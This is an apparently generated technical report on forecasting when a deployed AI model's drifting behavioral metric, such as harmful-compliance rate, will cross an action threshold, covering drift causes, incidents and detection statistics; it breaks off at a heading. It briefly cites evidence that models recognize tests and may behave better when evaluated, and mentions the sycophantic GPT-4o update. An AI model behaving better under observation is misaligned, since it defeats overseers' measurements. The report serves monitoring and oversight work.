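# Forecasting when a drifting behavioral metric of a deployed AI model will cross an action threshold

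## What is a time-to-threshold forecast?

A time-to-threshold forecast estimates when a changing quantity will reach a level fixed in advance. Engineers make such forecasts for worn tires and aging lasers, and medical statisticians make them for patients. In this report, the quantity is a behavioral metric of a deployed AI model. Such a metric summarizes in one number how the model behaves on a defined set of inputs, such as the share of harmful requests it complies with. The level is an action threshold, the value at which the model's operator has committed to act.

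The forecast matters because fixes take time. Suppose an operator sends its model harmful requests every week and grades 1,000 of the responses. The model now complies with 2% of the requests, the action threshold is 5%, and the rate seems to be rising by 0.25 percentage points a week. A fix has a lead time of six weeks, measured from the decision to make it to the day it takes effect.

The metric is 3 points below the threshold and rising 0.25 points a week, so it should cross in 12 weeks. If that forecast is right, the operator can wait until week 6, start on the fix with the rate at 3.5%, and have it working just as the rate reaches 5%. An operator who waited for the formal trigger would get the fix in week 18, with the rate at 6.5% if the trend held. This operator is hypothetical, but real operators also have to decide how far to trust such a forecast, and the rest of this report addresses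 that question.

### Where the number comes from

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes best practices and even common terminology for monitoring deployed models as at an early stage. It also lists detecting drift among the open difficulties. Drift here means a change over time in a metric's true value, as distinct from measurement noise.

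An operator may measure a metric by giving the model the same fixed list of prompts every week. Because the prompts don't change, any change in the metric comes from the model, the software around it or the grading. But the model may recognize that the prompts are a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the fixed list will show a lower rate of bad behavior than users encounter.

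The alternative is to sample real traffic. Williams and colleagues also did this, using AI graders on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. Sampling traffic mostly avoids the problem of models behaving differently when tested, but it makes the metric depend on what users ask. If more people start asking for dangerous things, the share of conversations that end badly rises even if the model hasn't changed. In the OpenAI data, the median misbehavior category varied more within a single deployment than between models, although changes to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) complicate that comparison.

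Models also answer partly at random, so one prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a recipe on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handle this with an elicitation probability p(x), the probability that a sampled response to prompt x shows the behavior in question. An evaluator estimates it by sampling many responses to x and counting. A rate metric is then the average of these probabilities over the inputs:

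m(t) = average over x of pₜ(x)

The subscript means that the model may answer differently at time t than it did before. The operator's 2% could mean that one prompt in fifty always works, or that every prompt works one time in fifty. Jones and colleagues found that risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They forecast how risk grows as an unchanging model receives more queries, which is a different problem from drift.

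Finally, the grader may be a human expert or an AI judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) reports that expert review can cost several dollars per item in fields such as healthcare and law, while an AI judge costs cents. The software it describes therefore takes in batches, such as a weekly slice of production traffic, in which the AI judge has labeled many items and humans have labeled a few.

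### What a threshold commits an operator to

Drug manufacturers use a strict kind of action threshold called an action limit. GMP-Verlag's *What is an action limit, and what happens when it is exceeded?* defines it as a predetermined value substantially outside the normal range, and exceeding it triggers "immediate formal action according to a predetermined plan". The manufacturer therefore agrees to both the limit and the response in advance and can't debate either once the limit is exceeded.

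An alert threshold is set below the action threshold to leave time to respond before the metric reaches the action threshold. The European manufacturing rules, reproduced in Connect 2 Cleanrooms' *Alert Level*, describe it as an early warning of potential drift that calls for scrutiny and follow-up but does not necessarily justify corrective action. Some AI companies now set similar early-warning levels.

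The data don't determine where to set the action threshold. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which describes a system for predicting when an AI agent will break a safety rule partway through a task, separates the predictive model from the threshold for intervening and treats that threshold as a policy decision. A medical agent should have a lower threshold than a coding assistant.

### Why one date is not enough

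Write m(t) for the true value of the metric at time t, and c for the action threshold. The crossing time is

T = min{t : m(t) ≥ c}

or in words, the first time at which the metric reaches the threshold. Reliability engineers use the same definition. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, give the example of a tire whose tread wears down until it passes a set depth. At that moment the tire counts as failed, though nothing has burst. (Maintenance engineers call the time left until then the remaining useful life.) Statisticians say "first hitting time" or "first passage time", and Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, count hospital stays, strikes and marriages among the things that fit the pattern. The clock need not run in weeks. For a tire it could run in miles, and for a model it could run in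 queries served.

Nobody knows the future path of the metric, so T is a random quantity. Clark and colleagues picture a bundle of possible paths approaching a horizontal line, the threshold. Each path crosses the line at a different time, and these times form the distribution of T. Moving the line can change that distribution greatly, even if the paths stay the same.

The single figure of 12 weeks leaves out how uncertain the crossing time is. Suppose the operator's rate starts at exactly 2% and changes linearly, so only the slope is uncertain. The estimated slope is 0.25 percentage points a week, with normally distributed error. If the standard error is 0.1, the chance of crossing within six weeks is about 0.6%, because the slope would have to be at least 0.5, which is 2.5 standard errors above the estimate. If the standard error is 0.25, the chance of crossing within six weeks, too soon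 for the fix even if work starts today, is 16%. There is also a 16% chance that the slope is zero or negative, in which case the metric never crosses. The median crossing time is 12 weeks in both cases.

A useful forecast gives P(T ≤ t), the probability that the metric will cross the threshold by time t, for each horizon the operator cares about, and assigns the remaining probability to never crossing. The average crossing time is not a substitute, because any chance of never crossing makes it infinite.

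Lee and Whitmore write T = ∞ for a path that never reaches the threshold. For simple processes, the probability of ever reaching it has a formula. Suppose a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk, starts at distance x₀ from the threshold and moves away from it at an average rate μ, with variance σ² per unit of time. The probability that it ever reaches the threshold is exp(−2x₀μ/σ²). If a metric is 3 points from the threshold and improves by an average of 0.05 points a week, with random weekly steps that have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its probability of ever crossing is still exp(−1.2), or 30%.

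The formula does not strictly fit a compliance rate, because a rate cannot fall below zero, and a random path that keeps bouncing off a floor will eventually reach any ceiling. Similarly, in the *SafetyDrift* model, every agent eventually commits a violation, with probability 1.0 from every starting state. Real agents stop when they finish their tasks, so the paper treats the probability of a violation within the expected task length as the relevant figure. For the operator of a deployed model, the relevant horizons are the lead time and the months until a new model replaces the current one, rather than unlimited time.

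### The true rate, the reading and the disposition

T refers to the true rate m(t), which nobody observes. What the operator gets each week is a reading, y(t) = m(t) + error.

Part of the error is sampling noise. At a true rate of 2%, a batch of 1,000 responses contains 20 harmful ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The apparent weekly rise of 0.25 percentage points amounts to two or three responses. Noise can also set off the formal trigger early. In week 10 of the straight-line path, the true rate is 4.5%, but the week's reading has about a one in four chance of being 5% or higher.

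Larger samples shrink that noise but don't correct a grader's bias. Merad and colleagues ran an AI judge on 568 conversations that experts had already labeled. The experts marked about 52.5% of them as risky, and the judge marked about 65.5%. The remedy is to have humans label a random subset, measure the judge's error on it, and correct the overall rate.

The choice of scoring method matters even more when there is no agreed right answer. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five safety benchmarks into prompts and scoring methods and tested every combination on 13 open models. On one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer rated 97% of responses unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The other three scorers gave figures between 29% and 45%, and the whole spread came from the scoring. A 5%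 threshold therefore means very little unless the operator specifies the prompts, judge and grading instructions and keeps them fixed. Changing the judge in week 7 could create or remove a crossing without any change in the model.

The rate is supposed to reflect a disposition, something like the model's general readiness to help with harm, which is presumably what people worry about when the rate rises. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure represents what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in construct validity.

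*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse explains AI models' scores on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If it did, one number per model should predict fairly well which prompts that model refuses. The researchers fitted statistical models to the results of 81 AI models on 398 prompts and tested them on held-out responses. The best version with one number per model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. Using separate numbers for direct requests, requests wrapped in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258, so the HarmBench score blends several tendencies.

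That result compares different models at one time and doesn't show how a single model drifts, but it suggests how the operator could misread a rise in the overall compliance rate. Suppose a quarter of the prompts ask for copyrighted text. If compliance on those prompts rises from 2% to 14% and compliance on the rest stays at 2%, the overall rate rises from 2% to 5%. That reaches the action threshold, perhaps when forecast, but the model is no more likely than before to help build a weapon.

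### Detecting, forecasting and deciding

A drift detector identifies a change that has already begun, which is a separate job from predicting where the drift leads. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) defines detection delay as the number of time steps between the onset of drift and the first alarm. The paper separately measures how long the system takes to get back under its risk threshold and how many steps it spends above it. A monitor could raise the alarm within a day and still leave the system above the threshold for months. Merad and colleagues' monitor raises its alarm once the data show, with a controlled risk of error, that the running average of the metric is above the threshold, which is too late to forecast the crossing.

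Unlike detecting a change, forecasting requires an assumption about how the metric will move next. A detector may correctly show that a rate rose from 1.5% to 2%, but the rate may then stay at 2% for a year. Past cases can help with the assumption, but they are often incomplete. If the operator retires its model in week 8 with the rate at 4%, before it reaches the threshold, we learn only that the crossing time was longer than eight weeks. Such a case is censored, meaning that observation ended before the event and gives only a lower bound on its time. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a lung cancer trial in which 70 of the 86 patients on radiotherapy alone relapsed. For the other 16, the researchers knew only how long each had gone without a relapse. Leaving such patients out would make relapse look faster than it was, and leaving out models that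 never crossed the threshold would likewise make a forecast predict crossings too early.

When to act depends on how harmful a crossing would be and how disruptive the fix is, as well as on the probability of crossing. In the version of the example with a 16% chance of crossing within the six-week lead time, the operator has ample reason to start today if the harm is grave and the fix is a filter that is easy to add. If the fix means pulling a product that hospitals rely on, the operator might reasonably spend another two weeks collecting data first.

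## How does the behavior of deployed models change over time?

Answering questions doesn't change a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. If the software, instructions, inputs and grader also stayed the same, the true rate m(t) would be constant, and it would either be past the action threshold from the start or never reach it. So if an operator's compliance rate really is climbing by 0.25 percentage points a week, something other than use is raising it, and the cause largely determines where the rate goes next.

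Answers to the same prompt vary even when the model hasn't changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts repeatedly to two small models with the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. The number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for a Llama model on a single local chip. This happens because servers process requests in batches, where the other requests slightly alter the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different chips (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Nicholson calls the variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it has no direction over time, so it is noise for forecasting purposes.

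### Updates under an unchanged name

Companies replace a deployed model's weights, often without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each involved new post-training, in which developers train the model further on ideal responses and then reward it for answers that score well.

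*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like one such replacement. The study tested how chatbots respond to users who are becoming delusional. Another AI model played the user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 opening messages, many of them about conspiracies or manic states. A GPT-5 grader scored each reply for bad behaviors, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

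In early October 2025 they tested ChatGPT-5 through an API, the channel by which software sends requests to a model, under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. They compared the results with those that Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had built on, got under the same name with the same 14 openings in mid-August. In August, bad behaviors outweighed good ones about ten to one. In October the good outweighed the bad, by the same order of magnitude. (Human graders found a milder October ratio, about 2.6 to 1.)

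The difference in scores probably came from a change in the model rather than in the test. GPT-4o, which was also tested through the API in both months, scored about the same each time, and a change in the simulated user or the grader would probably have affected its scores too. The test could still have changed, because the August run came from the original benchmark rather than from this study.

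The most likely cause is an update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's default model on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update was meant to improve responses to people in distress. On OpenAI's deliberately hard mental-health prompts, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% for the August 15 version to 92.6% for the October 3 version. The name gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so it should have switched to the new version too, although Kirgis and colleagues don't draw that connection. The update hardly changed some other metrics, such as the score on extremism prompts, which went from 93.3% to 92.5%.

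If nothing else changed in between, weekly readings through September would have been flat, and a trend line fitted to them could not have predicted the change in October.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions. By August 2026, two models could share one name at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for that month's update, describes a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in use in Codex, the company's coding product.

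Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, and rose again with GPT-5.4. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them. The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, and the word "goblin" appeared in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop, in which training rewards a tic, the model produces it more often, and its outputs then become training data.

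### How often do endpoints change?

Kirgis and colleagues detected one change at one endpoint, meaning one model at one provider's address. To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

Their method relies on the way a model writes. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded these log probabilities. Because the values fluctuate from request to request, they compared averages. Let āᵢ be the mean log probability of token i over 24 hourly readings, and bᵢ its mean over the next 24. The test statistic is

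S = average over tokens i of |āᵢ − bᵢ|

They flagged a change when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 readings. The first condition filters out small shifts, since an S of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The second prevents false alarms from endpoints whose readings normally vary a lot.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints.

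| Provider | Changes flagged | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
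| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might reasonably expect to be stable. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about the changes found so far. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so the count is based only on statistics.

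With the researchers' method, hourly monitoring of one endpoint costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods they tested. In laboratory trials on deliberately modified models, it could detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. It works only where the API returns log probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. A flagged change may not matter to users. One at Chutes, for example, probably came from a superficial edit to the software that translates between tokens and text. An alarm is a reason to measure the behavioral metric again, but it doesn't show which way the metric moved.

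If changes arrive at random at 0.86 per endpoint-year, an operator who rents a model has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one during a 12-week forecast. At Fireworks' rate, the chance is about 40%. OpenAI's endpoints had no observed changes, but the data cover only 6.9 endpoint-years and are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. Those endpoints also included fixed, dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is much less stable. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year in ChatGPT, the chance of at least one in 12 weeks is about 68%.

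### Three incidents and how long they took to find

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI writes that the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout to identify the problem, and another two to fix it fully.

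OpenAI had no sycophancy metric in its launch process, so no formal trigger could have fired. Its other offline evaluations (tests run outside live use) generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

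In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to find bugs in the systems that serve its models, partly because the bugs affected few requests at first. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a bug introduced on August 5 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. If an operator had sampled 1,000 requests that week, about eight would have been misrouted. Even if all eight had produced harmful responses, a harmful-response rate of 2% would have risen by less than two standard deviations of its sampling noise.

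Deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced two more bugs, which corrupted the choice of tokens and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. It deployed the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the bug appeared. Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12 that it had found the root causes of all the problems, and it closed the incident on September 17. Its regular evaluations had missed the degradation, partly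 because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a stretch of complaints to three changes, none of which touched the weights:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. It reversed this on April 7, after 34 days.
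- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10, after 15 days.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. This hurt the quality of the code, and the company removed it on April 20.

The evaluations again did not reproduce the problems at first, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the instruction about length. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

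Operators who rent a model have even less information about why its behavior changes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that the same shift could come from new weights, revised safety policies, altered serving software or ordinary randomness, and that providers rarely disclose enough to tell which. In their small trial, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, chance could also explain the result.

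### Requests, memory and graders

A metric sampled from live traffic depends on the mix of requests, sometimes strongly. For example, ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. If twice as many responses had come from Nerdy, total goblin mentions would have risen by about two-thirds without any change to the model.

Behavior also depends on how users access the model. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as on ChatGPT's website. A metric that pools both would rise if users moved from the website to the API.

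Using a fixed set of prompts removes the effect of changes in the prompt mix, but the results can disagree with measurements from live traffic. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.1 system card that online measurements can capture shifts in how people use its models, while its offline evaluations concentrate on conversations close to a worst case. The two disagreed for the August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced in simulated conversations with difficult users, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online tests. Whether this release moved the metric closer to the action threshold therefore depends on which measurement the operator had tied to the threshold.

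Agents, which are models that work through long tasks using software tools, may also drift because they carry notes and earlier exchanges forward, so their inputs change as they work. This is perhaps the most natural way for a model with fixed weights to change gradually, but there is little evidence for it. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Kirgis and colleagues found changes within single conversations. On the website, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's built up and peaked near the end. They could not test memory that carries over between conversations. Nicholson cites work on "agent drift" that leaves open whether long-running agents stabilize or keep degrading. If they do keep degrading, turns or tasks completed are probably a better unit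 of time for forecasting than weeks.

Finally, the grader can change. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so scores in one system card are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards. A trend plotted from successive cards may therefore reflect changes in the graders rather than in the models. OpenAI avoids this by retesting old models alongside new ones.

### Which shapes can a trend forecast?

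Most of these changes were steps: the metric stayed at one level until somebody changed something, then moved to another. Its earlier slope does not help forecast such a step. ChatGPT-5's reversal, the GPT-4o update and at least two of the three Claude Code changes fit this pattern.

A gradual rollout can disguise a step as a steady ramp. Suppose the old version complies with a share a of harmful requests and the new version with a share b, and let s(t) be the share of traffic that the new version handles at time t. Then

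m(t) = (1 − s(t))·a + s(t)·b

Suppose the metric is 2% for the old version of a model and 4% for the new one, and the operator moves another tenth of its traffic to the new version each week. The overall metric rises by 0.2 percentage points a week until the rollout ends in week 10, then levels off at 4%. A straight line fitted to the rise would wrongly predict that the metric crosses a 5% threshold in week 15. If the new version's rate were 6%, the metric would cross the threshold midway through week 8. The operator can tell these cases apart in the first week, without a trend, by grading the new version's responses separately to estimate its rate.

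Several sudden changes that overlap can also look like one gradual change. Claude Code's three problems started at different times and affected different users, so an overall quality score could have fallen for weeks with no single cause. Extrapolating that decline would have meant assuming that Anthropic would keep introducing problems at the same rate.

Acceleration is harder to forecast. A forecast of Anthropic's misrouting rate made on August 28 would have relied on a rate of about 0.8%, and three days later the rate peaked at 16%. Anthropic reports only a few data points, so it isn't clear whether the rate climbed smoothly. Mentions of goblins also increased, though from one release to the next, and a feedback loop gave some reason to expect further increases. A curve based on a mechanism like that is more likely to forecast well than one fitted to the numbers alone. Fine-tuning experiments,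 which a later section covers, are a better place to study such curves.

Trends in a behavioral metric usually reverse because somebody intervenes. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, its models mentioned goblins less often. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which had begun training before the company found the cause. Both changes resulted from OpenAI's decisions, and there was no sign of either in the earlier counts.

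Of these shapes, a simple trend forecasts only the steady ramp well, and only if the ramp's cause lasts until the metric crosses the threshold. Accumulating memory or slow changes in the mix of users could produce a ramp. None of the documented incidents is a clear example of one within a single unchanged version. Such ramps may be rare, or companies may write fewer postmortems about slow changes.

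Forecasts of step changes caused by releases should start from the release schedule. The chance of crossing by a given date is the chance that a release arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that the new version's rate is at or above the threshold. A developer can estimate both more precisely because it knows its own release dates and can test the candidate before launch. An operator who rents the model has to estimate them without that information. At 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, if one change in ten pushed the metric over the threshold, the chance of such a crossing within 12 weeks would be about 2%.

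A release also ends the old trend. If a new version arrives in week 5 of the 12-week forecast, the 0.25-point weekly slope describes a model no longer in service, so the operator has to measure the new version's level and restart the forecast from there.

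## How can one tell that a metric has begun to drift?

An operator can restart its forecast after a change only if it knows the change happened. Sometimes it can find out from release notes. Otherwise it has to rely on the readings, and readings of a rate near 2% move by about half a percentage point from week to week even when the model stays the same.

### How noisy is a weekly reading?

If n graded responses are independent and the true rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is

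√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a 2% rate, a weekly reading based on 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The difference between two weekly readings has a standard error of about 0.63 points. So if the true rate is rising by 0.25 points a week, the measured rate will still fall about one week in three.

Responses are often not independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests models with six wordings of each question. Answers to the six wordings are correlated, so Kaplan counts questions, not wordings, as the independent units. If responses come in groups of k and any two in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of their average grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Suppose the operator draws a fresh set of 100 questions each week and collects ten responses to each, for a total of 1,000, and responses to the same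 question have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error is then 0.85 points rather than 0.44. Kaplan cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would mean that a reported 0.44 should be between 0.74 and 1.1.

Using a fixed list of prompts avoids part of this problem, because differences between prompts cancel when the operator compares one week with another. In the extreme case where one prompt in fifty always works and the rest never do, the reading is exactly 2% every week until something changes. However, the reading describes only those prompts.

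An inconsistent grader also adds noise. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a true rate of 2% is measured as about 3%, with a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. But in Kaplan's experiments on two small open models, most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

Kaplan's simplest precaution is a null test: sample the same model twice and compare the results. The true difference is zero, so whatever difference appears is noise. Any operator can do this before relying on a formula, and it also catches correlations that nobody thought of. (With such checks in place, Kaplan's test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.)

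### Why not just test every week?

The obvious procedure is to raise an alarm whenever a week's reading is significantly above 2%, at the usual 5% level. A single test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the operator runs a new test every week, and GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to Merad and colleagues' software, gives the chance of at least one false alarm after t tests as

1 − (1 − α)^t

At α = 5%, that is 46% after 12 weeks and 93% after a year.

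In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, on simulated streams assembled from real AI judges' scores, and repeated the test after each new observation. On streams in which nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

Running each weekly test at a stricter significance level of 0.1% lowers the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 5%. But each test uses only that week's data. Three readings of 2.8% in a row would each fall well short of significance at that level, even though they would just reach it if tested together.

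### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It accumulates evidence from one response to the next. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the general method. For a jump from 2% to 4%, CUSUM works as follows.

1. Score each response by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of its probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one. A harmful response scores ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693, and a harmless one scores ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.
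2. Add each score to a running sum W. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero: W ← max(0, W + score).
3. Raise the alarm when W reaches a level b.

One harmful response offsets about 34 harmless ones. While the true rate is 2%, the average score is −0.0063 and the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, the average is +0.0079 and the sum rises. Because of the reset, a long quiet stretch doesn't build up a negative total that later drift would have to offset.

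The alarm level trades false alarms against speed. The average run length is the mean number of responses before a false alarm when nothing has changed. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, setting b to the logarithm of the desired run length guarantees at least that run length. For one false alarm per 100,000 responses, or about one every two years at 1,000 a week, b is ln(100,000), or 11.5. The detection delay is then approximately

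b / D = 11.5 / 0.0079 ≈ 1,450 graded responses

or about a week and a half. D is the average score after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

This formula becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare, and the guarantee behind b is conservative. A closer calculation for this example gives roughly 20 million responses between false alarms at b = 11.5. An operator willing to accept one false alarm per 100,000 responses could lower b to about 6.2 and detect the jump after roughly 700 responses.

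The size of the jump matters far more. The table applies the cautious formula to four jumps from 2%, with the CUSUM tuned to each new rate.

| New rate | Average evidence per response (D) | Responses until alarm | Weeks at 1,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0267 | 430 | 0.4 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,450 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 5,200 | 5.2 |
| 2.5% | 0.0006 | 19,500 | 19.5 |

A jump a quarter as large takes 13 times as long to detect, because the evidence in each response grows roughly with the square of the jump's size.

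No other rule can do much better than CUSUM on the same data. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden showed in 1971 that as false alarms become rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible. Later proofs made the result exact, but it assumes that responses are independent and that the operator knows both rates.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical methods often require the distribution before the change to be known or simple, which is impractical for the free-form inputs and outputs of generative AI. This objection is weaker once a grader has labeled each response harmful or harmless, because the operator then needs only a baseline rate, though that rate must be accurate. In the 2%-to-4% CUSUM, the average score turns positive at a true rate of about 2.9%.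 If the model's normal rate is 3%, the sum will eventually trigger an alarm even without drift.

Dependence between interactions is the more serious problem for live traffic. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using change-point detection on deployed models, but stresses that each interaction depends on the last because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back in. In the example, 17 harmful responses in a row would be enough to set off the alarm, and a single user could produce them by repeating a successful jailbreak. An operator could limit this by counting each user once a day.

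### Betting against "no drift"

A CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Anytime-valid monitoring instead limits the chance of *ever* giving one, no matter how often the operator checks.

The usual explanation involves a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with $1. Each harmful response doubles the money, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.98 (more exactly, 0.96/0.98). If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

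0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For a 5% lifetime risk of a false alarm, the operator raises the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches $20.

The logarithms of the two multipliers are CUSUM's scores, so this is the same running sum without the reset. Leaving out the reset makes the lifetime guarantee possible, but it slows detection when the change comes late. If the rate jumps to 4% on the first day, wealth reaches $20 after about 380 responses. If it jumps after ten quiet weeks, the gambler has already lost nearly everything and needs about 8,400 responses to reach $20.

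Practical monitors reduce these losses by varying bet sizes. GLIDE averages over all bet sizes, and Li sets each bet from the results so far. GLIDE still reacts slowly to drift because it tracks the average rate since monitoring began. According to its documentation, the delay grows with the length of the stable period before the drift. Using only recent batches restores some sensitivity.

GLIDE uses a few human labels to correct the bias in many cheap AI labels:

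rate = AI judge's rate on responses without human labels + average of (human label − AI label) on the rest

The software also adjusts how much weight the judge gets. When Merad and colleagues tried this on the conversations with the biased judge described earlier, 100 human labels plus 468 AI verdicts gave as precise an estimate as 143 to 157 human labels alone. This reduction in human labeling is useful but modest, and it depends on how well the judge agrees with people.

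The recommended minimum is 50 human labels per batch, so that the monitor's normal approximation holds. That is probably too few for a rare behavior, because at a 2% rate, 50 labels contain only one harmful response on average.

### Did the model change, or the grader?

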